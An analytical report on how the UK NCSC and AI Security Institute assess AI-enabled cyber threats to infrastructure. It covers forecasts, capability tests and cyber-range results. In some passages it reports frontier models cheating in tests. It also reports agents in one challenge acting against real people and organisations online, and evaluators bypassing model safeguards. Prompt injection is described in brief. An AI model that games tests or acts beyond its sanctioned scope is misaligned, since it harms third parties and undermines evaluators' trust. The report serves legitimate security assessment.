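# How the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute judge AI-enabled cyber threats to infrastructure

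## The two bodies and the NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Two UK government bodies publish judgements on how artificial intelligence affects the threat of cyber attack. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government described the NCSC to Parliament as the national technical authority for cyber security. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the mission of giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI dates its launch to the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up its parent department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

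The NCSC writes intelligence assessments, in which its analysts combine secret and open sources to judge what attackers are likely to do. AISI runs capability tests, setting an AI model a hacking task and recording how far it gets. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because criminals may never use an ability that a model shows in a test, and may do great harm with a model that scores poorly.

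Both are relevant to critical national infrastructure (CNI), the systems and services, such as power, water, health and transport, whose loss would seriously harm the country. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT). The UK government's *Cyber security vulnerabilities of operational technologies* describes OT as programmable hardware and software for monitoring, controlling and managing industrial operations. An intruder in office IT, which handles email, documents and accounts, can steal or lock data, while one who reaches the OT may be able to stop a pump or cut the power. Most of what the NCSC wrote about AI in 2024 and 2025 concerns getting into networks of any kind, with relatively little about the controllers used in OT.

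### The probability yardstick

When NCSC analysts write "likely", they mean a range of probabilities. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, developed a common scale for such terms in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK intelligence community now use an updated form of it. The official version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

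| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy (Defence Intelligence, 2023). Analysts use words instead of figures for much the same reason, since most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data.

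Under the official system, analysts state how probable something is and also rate their confidence in that judgement as high, moderate or low. The confidence rating depends on how good the information is, how carefully they have worked through it and how fast the subject is changing. It can distinguish a "likely" based on many intercepted messages from a "likely" based on an analogy and a few press reports.

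### January 2024: better phishing, and little help inside the network

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. It judged that by early 2026 AI would "almost certainly" have made cyber attacks both more numerous and more damaging, which on the yardstick means a probability of 95% or more. It expected the increase to come from attackers using existing methods more effectively. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

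The analysts expected the effect to be uneven, and they set out the differences in a table. They sorted attackers into three groups by skill and resources, split an attack into five stages, and rated the uplift, meaning the improvement in an attacker's ability that comes from AI, for each group at each stage. The stages follow a typical intrusion:

- reconnaissance, or researching the target;
- social engineering, or tricking people into giving up passwords or clicking a link, typically through phishing emails;
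- making tools, such as malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw);
- lateral movement, from the first compromised machine to others on the same network;
- exfiltration, or copying data out.

The rating scale is easy to misread because "uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift". From lowest to highest, the ratings are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

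| Stage | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Social engineering | Significant (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Making tools | Moderate (from low base) | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | None | Minimal | Minimal |
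| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC gave its highest rating to the least skilled attackers, for phishing. Generative AI could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write lure documents without the spelling and translation mistakes that give many of them away. The rating described improvement "from low base", so a novice could improve more than anyone else and still be far behind a state agency. Criminals often use phishing to gain access for ransomware attacks, in which they lock or steal data and demand payment, so the NCSC thought it likely that AI would add to the global ransomware threat.

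In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with getting into a network and least with lateral movement, where it forecast minimal uplift for the two stronger groups and none for novices. It expected AI to make existing lateral movement techniques somewhat more efficient, but thought the work would still depend on human experts. This row is probably the most relevant to infrastructure, although the NCSC did not single it out, because control systems commonly sit behind an office network, and an intruder who gets in by phishing email has to move through that network to reach them.

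The table's row on tools is hard to reconcile with the surrounding text. The table gives novices a moderate uplift in malware and exploits, but in the text the analysts judged it highly likely that any limited uplift in this area would stay with attackers who were already capable. Perhaps the table counts crude malware and the text refers to more serious work, but the NCSC did not say. For the strongest states, the row gives a probability, while every other cell in the table gives a size. This seems to be because AI could produce malware that slips past current security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of exploits, and the analysts saw a realistic possibility that some highly capable states had large enough collections.

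The NCSC saw data, expertise and money as the main limits on attackers' use of AI. It judged it highly likely that only the few attackers with all three could use AI in sophisticated ways, and it thought more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Read literally, this meant a 25% to 35% chance that those uses would appear within the next eleven months. The NCSC did not expect the limits to last. Stolen data would train better models, and capable groups would almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. There was also a realistic possibility that expertise and resources would matter less as better models spread.

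All of these forecasts depend on a stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period. The analysts' glossary defines this as an advanced AI system with a transformative impact on society, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. They advised keeping the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could matter greatly for malware and for exploits of zero-days, which are software flaws with no fix yet. They did not say how likely the assumption was to hold. Models could also become much better at hacking without anyone calling the result transformative, and the assessment has no separate scenario for that.

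The assessment contains almost nothing specific about CNI and nothing at all about OT. It mentions resilience problems for "UK government and the private sector" but gives no further detail. Only ten weeks earlier, the NCSC (2023) had warned of an "enduring and significant" threat to the sectors that supply drinking water, electricity, communications and transport. But it attributed that threat largely to hostile states and state-aligned groups, and the AI risk it stressed in that warning was to elections.

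### May 2025: how the argument reaches infrastructure

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025, the opening day of its CYBERUK conference. The minister Pat McFadden launched it with a speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, in which he said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment (McFadden, 2025). This time the key judgements include CNI. The assessment covers intrusion into computer systems but not other uses of AI, such as influence operations.

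When a software maker releases a security fix, it also alerts attackers to the flaw, and anyone who has not installed the fix is exposed. In 2024 the NCSC noted that attackers were getting quicker at exploiting such flaws. By 2025 it put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further and increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

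The next step in the NCSC's reasoning is slow patching, which is a particular problem for OT. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* later pointed out that OT networks frequently contain obsolete products because operators keep equipment for so long. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a controller, it may never get a fix, even if its owner installs updates promptly. The NCSC therefore concluded that faster exploitation would "highly likely" contribute to an increased threat to CNI or its supply chains, particularly to OT with lower levels of security.

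Each step of the reasoning is plausible, and 80% to 90% is a strong rating, but it applies to a modest claim. "Contribute to an increased threat" gives no size for the increase, and a threat can rise without any attack succeeding. The NCSC did not estimate how many OT systems an attacker could reach from the internet, or how many of them run software with known flaws. An operator would need both figures to turn the judgement into an estimate of risk.

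Prompt patching does not help against zero-days. Some skilled attackers can build their own AI systems or fine-tune existing ones, which means training a finished model further for a special purpose. The NCSC judged that AI would highly likely improve these attackers' ability to find and exploit zero-days by 2027. In January 2024 it had seen only a "realistic possibility" that AI would improve malware and exploits for the most capable states. The stated likelihood rose from somewhat under 50% to 80% or more in fifteen months, though the comparison is rough because the two statements differ in scope and cover different periods.

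In the assessment's best-known sentence, the NCSC saw "a realistic possibility" that critical systems would be more exposed to advanced attackers by 2027. On the yardstick, that phrase means a probability of 40% to just under 50%, which is a stronger warning than it conveys in everyday English. The sentence begins "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations", so the estimate applies only if defences fall behind or stand still. The NCSC gave no probability for that condition. If, purely for illustration, the condition had a 50% chance of being met, and critical systems would be no more exposed otherwise, the overall probability would be 20% to 25%. That is around "highly unlikely" or "unlikely" on the same scale.

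The NCSC's press release was less careful than its assessment. The title, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide' created by AI threats*, left out both the condition and the odds. Further down, the NCSC wrote that AI developers "will almost certainly prioritise" speed over sufficient security. In the assessment, it had written only that "there is a risk" of this, a phrase that isn't on the yardstick. The assessment is therefore the better source for judging the NCSC's forecasts.

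The divide in that headline is a separate, unconditional judgement. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but the NCSC saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a "large proportion" that are more vulnerable. The NCSC did not say which side CNI operators would be on, but its remark about poorly secured OT suggests that at least some would be among the more vulnerable.

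Attackers can also get into CNI through its operators' AI systems, without using AI themselves. Organisations are connecting AI systems to their data, company networks and OT, and each connection gives an intruder something new to attack. The 2024 assessment expressly excluded this subject. In 2025 the NCSC judged it almost certain that attackers would exploit these connections, and named four techniques that already worked. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions that make a model misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The other two techniques are exploiting ordinary software flaws and tampering with suppliers. The danger depends on what the AI system can reach. An intruder could do far more through an assistant with access to plant controls than through one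 that only drafts text. The NCSC did not report how common such connections were in British infrastructure.

### Automation and surprise

The NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", and said skilled people would have to stay involved. This judgement covers only advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish. The NCSC was almost certain that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of the work, such as finding and exploiting flaws, or changing their malware quickly to avoid detection. It thought it highly likely that such teams of people and machines would be harder to track unless defenders had effective AI of their own.

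"Unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance, and an operator planning for the loss of a water supply would not normally ignore a one-in-four chance. In 2025 the analysts replaced the 2024 assumption about transformative AI with a short warning that AI and its use in cyber operations were changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely". If "likely" has its formal meaning there, they saw a 55% to 75% chance of surprise, about twice the chance they gave to fully automated advanced attacks. They did not say what kind of surprise they meant or which of their judgements it would undermine. The NCSC has since published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028.

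### What a reader cannot check

The NCSC says it draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, but it does not show which sources support which judgements. For example, the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research victims, find flaws, write basic malware and sort stolen data. Somebody had presumably seen this happen, but the published text contains no cases or counts. It also gives no reference for the statement that attackers now exploit flaws within days of their disclosure.

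Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), which apply across the intelligence assessment community, analysts should keep a fully referenced copy of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for and any evidence against every judgement. Fuller versions of the two published assessments therefore ought to exist, and officials with the right clearance can presumably consult them, but the public cannot. Because the published versions also omit confidence ratings, outside readers cannot tell whether a given "highly likely" is based on a solid body of intelligence or on reasoning about where the technology was heading.

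Outsiders can still compare the forecasts with events, though some judgements are much easier to test than others. Under the same standards, judgements should be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The judgement on fully automated attacks comes close to meeting this test, though people could disagree about what "advanced" means. The leading judgement of 2025, that AI will almost certainly make intrusions more effective and so raise the frequency and intensity of cyber threats, is much harder to prove wrong. The NCSC set no baseline for it. In the launch speech, McFadden said the NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of cyber attacks in the previous year, of which 90 were significant and 12 were in the most severe class, three times as many as the year before, but did not say how many involved AI.

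## The Frontier AI Trends Report and the pace of AI hacking skill

AISI explains more about how it reaches its judgements than the NCSC does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI models, starting in November 2023, and gives success rates, numbers of attempts and error bars. Outsiders still cannot repeat the tests, because AISI keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. It also does not name the models in its charts.

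### How AISI tests hacking skill

AISI's figures for hacking skill come mainly from narrow cyber tasks, each a self-contained test of one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The model succeeds if it retrieves a short piece of text, the "flag", that AISI has hidden in a target system. These tasks are mainly relevant to making tools, one of the five stages of attack in the NCSC's 2024 table. They provide little evidence of how well a model can move through a network, which AISI tests separately in cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack.

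AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. The last column below gives the mix in a set of 70 tasks, out of 96 in all, that AISI used in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Level | Human experience | AISI's examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
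| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | Ransomware developers, security analysts | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veterans with deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The apprentice level covers much the same people as the NCSC's least skilled group of attackers, though AISI defines the level inconsistently and elsewhere equates it with less than a year's experience. The expert level has so few tasks that solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

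A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI has each model try each task several times. The December 2025 report normally used ten attempts, and much of AISI's later testing used five. AISI calculates the success rate for each task, then averages those rates. An average of 50% could come from a model that always solves half the tasks or from one that solves every task half the time. The second model would be more useful to an attacker who can try again.

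Scores also depend on the token budget and the scaffold. The token budget caps how much text the model may process in one attempt, and AISI often sets it at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The scaffold is the software that gives the model instructions and lets it run commands and use tools. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, and the model's success rate on a development set of tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI had not retrained the model, so a patient attacker might find similar gains in a model that testers had already scored.

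### Results up to late 2025

In late 2023 the best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By December 2025 AISI put the figure at 50%. During 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete even one expert-level task.

The models did much worse when they had to combine skills. In one of AISI's cyber ranges, an attacker has to find nine flags in sequence, and AISI published results for the first three. Models were getting better at finding the first flag, the easiest of the three, but their success rates on the second and third remained low, even though AISI scored each flag separately. These results were consistent with the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

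The passage on critical infrastructure in AISI's report contains data almost entirely about finance. AISI examined over 1,000 public connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and sorted them by how much they let an agent do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI counted public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed. It gave no figures for power, water or transport, or for the connections between AI systems and OT that the NCSC had warned about.

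AISI wrote that its report "should not be read as a forecast", and that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions. But it also published an estimate of how fast AI hacking skill was growing, which readers can easily extend into the future.

### Time horizons and doubling times

AISI measures growth in AI hacking skill with a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The method estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI would expect the model to complete 80% of tasks that take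 an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones AISI tested. The model itself may take much more or less time than the expert.

If horizons grow exponentially, a simple formula describes them:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months that have passed, and d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 8 months, a year contains 1.5 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 2.8. With 4.7 months, a year contains about 2.55 doublings, which multiply it by about 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, the results are:

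| Time passed | d = 8 months | d = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 45 minutes | about 94 minutes |
| 24 months | about 2 hours | about 9 hours |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time. But the two estimates differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of more than four after two years, so the choice of doubling time matters to anyone planning over several years, as infrastructure operators must.

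### From eight months to 4.7, and then off the scale

AISI made both estimates of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months, which it described as an upper bound. The chart in its December report showed task length growing from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, at a 50% success rate. In February 2026 AISI estimated 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate. The higher success rate does not explain the difference, because the November estimate was 8 months at both rates.

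The February estimate and the December chart cover different periods, which might explain part of the difference between them. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared. The December chart also included the slower progress of 2023. The lower number may therefore reflect progress that sped up in the winter of 2024–25, rather than that of 2025–26, and took a year to show in the data. METR's results for software engineering, a broader but related skill, also support this, since AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

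Two models then exceeded both trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

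By then AISI's tests were almost too short to measure the most capable models. Its longest narrow task takes a human expert 12 hours, so a model that nearly always succeeds at that length could have a horizon of 15 hours or 50. Other testers had the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the two models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which helped to hide Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford University that models were now reaching top scores within months on tests meant to last for years.

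### How far to trust the estimates

Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI accepts that a larger sample could move the estimates in either direction. The human times are also uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest. AISI argues that human timings are a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. The trend also depends on a small number of models, so AISI recalculated it with each one left out in turn. Before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the example above, the horizon after a year would therefore be between 84 and 122 minutes.

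The token budget is a bigger problem because it makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap to 50 million tokens in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. A run at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal group could easily afford. AISI says the low cap keeps results comparable over the years. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

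In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how the cap affects the trend. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first, and newer models make better use of a larger budget than older ones. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the growth trend for models of the previous year became about 60% steeper. AISI concluded that the doubling time depends partly on the test's budget. If the same 60% applied to the 4.7-month estimate, doubling would take about three months, though AISI has not published that figure. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

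Cheating, on the other hand, could inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests, but AISI checks transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

The estimates probably understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model on this kind of task. But they cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and the targets are not power stations or waterworks. For infrastructure, the estimates are most relevant to the NCSC's argument about slow patching.

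AISI announced no new doubling time between July and late November 2026, but later tests suggest that progress continued. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on 226 hacking challenges using real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

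### How long safeguards on closed models buy time

The AI models best at hacking have so far been closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model and strip out its trained refusals, and the developer cannot monitor or ban these users or recall the copies. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore roughly how long defenders have before a given level of hacking skill becomes available without these controls.

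In July 2026 AISI put that lag at 4 to 7 months. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and in cyber ranges about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

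Open models can lag by fewer months without being closer in skill. If closed models double their horizon every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means their horizons are about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as those of open models. If they double it every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means their horizons are about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough comparison suggests that open models may have matched the faster progress of closed models without catching up. The shorter lag still gives defenders less time to install fixes and replace equipment before an open model has the same skill.

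Prices are also falling. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored similarly to Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

If open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of projection because its result could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat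 GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading closed models, though it does not express the gap in months. On 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The lag also gives less protection if attackers can misuse the closed models themselves. By December 2025 AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. The best safeguards had improved a great deal. One attack took AISI's experts over seven hours, while a similar one had taken ten minutes on a model from six months earlier. But both attacks involved requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily, and AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of request through.

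## AISI's simulated attacks on company and industrial networks

AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether a model can plan an attack, carry it out across several machines and recover when something fails. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes traditional flag-finding tests as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, with little of the monitoring that real defenders use.

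AISI has reported results for three ranges that bear on infrastructure:

- **The Last Ones** is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The steps fall into nine milestones, and the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).
- **Cooling Tower** is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a form of OT. The range also has sections of ordinary IT.
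- **Zero Energy** is a company network with much stronger security, which AISI built in consultation with the NCSC.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), citing AISI's technical paper, reports that Zero Energy's fictional owner does sensitive commercial research, though the name suggests a power company. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Cooling Tower is therefore the only one of the three ranges with an industrial target.

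In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network, and AISI has left a series of weaknesses for it to find. The model's main task is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to the next. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers least with lateral movement.

### The first two ranges

AISI's first study of these ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had a larger token limit, completed 22 of the 32 steps.

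The model completed less of the attack in that run when progress is measured by time instead of steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack but only about 6 for the part the model completed, so the remaining ten steps made up more than half the work. The human estimate is uncertain, since AISI put the total at 20 hours in an April 2026 post.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of completed attack steps, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker could get the same gains by spending more money, without needing more skill.

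Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, a gain of about six. If the pattern continued, it would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million. On this rough comparison, switching to the newer model added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in the token budget.

Models made much slower progress on Cooling Tower. The most recent models in the first study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. These models were still the first to complete any steps reliably.

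Within a few months, a model had completed both ranges. The table below gives the published counts of full completions, including the later results on Zero Energy. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, assuming the attempts were independent.

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
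| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Both versions of Mythos Preview could complete the attack in The Last Ones, but ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at it. An attacker may not need high reliability. With a 30% success rate and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 83%. On a real network, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the other four.

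After the April tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the security design. The network has several protections that The Last Ones lacks, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on each computer. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, and told the models only to take administrative control of the research section's Windows systems.

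AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, but a technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. This became the headline figure, but typical runs were much slower and more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some press coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares the time taken to complete a test with the time taken to build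 it, and does not show how long a human attacker would take.

How the models worked may matter more than their speed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could make much of its progress by recognising familiar weaknesses. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

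AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models have the second ability, but it does not show that they have the first, which concerns real critical systems.

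Several conditions made the range easier than a comparable real network:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it vets anyone who wants broader access for security work.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.
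- No person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place from 10 to 13 November.

The foothold is probably a realistic starting point, since attackers often get one by phishing, and the NCSC's 2024 table gave phishing its highest rating for AI help. But the result does not show whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

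The missing updates matter less for infrastructure than for a modern office, because a two-month delay is short for operational technology (OT).

The test was also harder because the models had no internet access, no human helper and no real users to deceive. The network was small and had no cloud services, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and did not measure how much the models could help a skilled person.

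The lack of internet access followed an incident in an earlier test. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that agents in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge had acted against real people and organisations online, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

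### What Cooling Tower shows about industrial attacks

Cooling Tower is the AISI range most like a power station or waterworks, but its results are hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the IT sections. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT.

The newer version completed the range three times, so it must have got past the IT sections that had stopped the older one. A full completion should also include the industrial steps, but AISI did not say how the model had done in each part when it announced the result in May. The model may have become better at attacking industrial systems, or it may have improved only at IT, and the industrial part was never very difficult once a model could reach it. Success rates for each of the seven steps would help to show which explanation is right.

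Either explanation should concern infrastructure operators. Under the first, models are learning OT-specific skills. Under the second, the office network was the main obstacle in the simulation, and models have since become much better at getting through office networks. Zero Energy strengthens the evidence for that improvement, but it has no industrial part, so it cannot show what a model would do after reaching the controls.

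### How much live defenders would help

Tests by other organisations suggest that models have been worse at hiding than at breaking in. *AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 study by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading models could exploit real flaws in websites and make progress through company-like networks. But their results varied widely between runs, they struggled with long attacks, and they left warning signs on defended networks.

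Those models came before the Astra models, which are much better at attacking but may not have improved as much at evasion. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol separate sets of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that pattern holds on real networks, an alert security team might catch an attack that would have succeeded in Zero Energy.

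Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened, in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no agreed technical meaning and the two organisations used different targets. AISI's result does not show that the model can break into every well-secured system.

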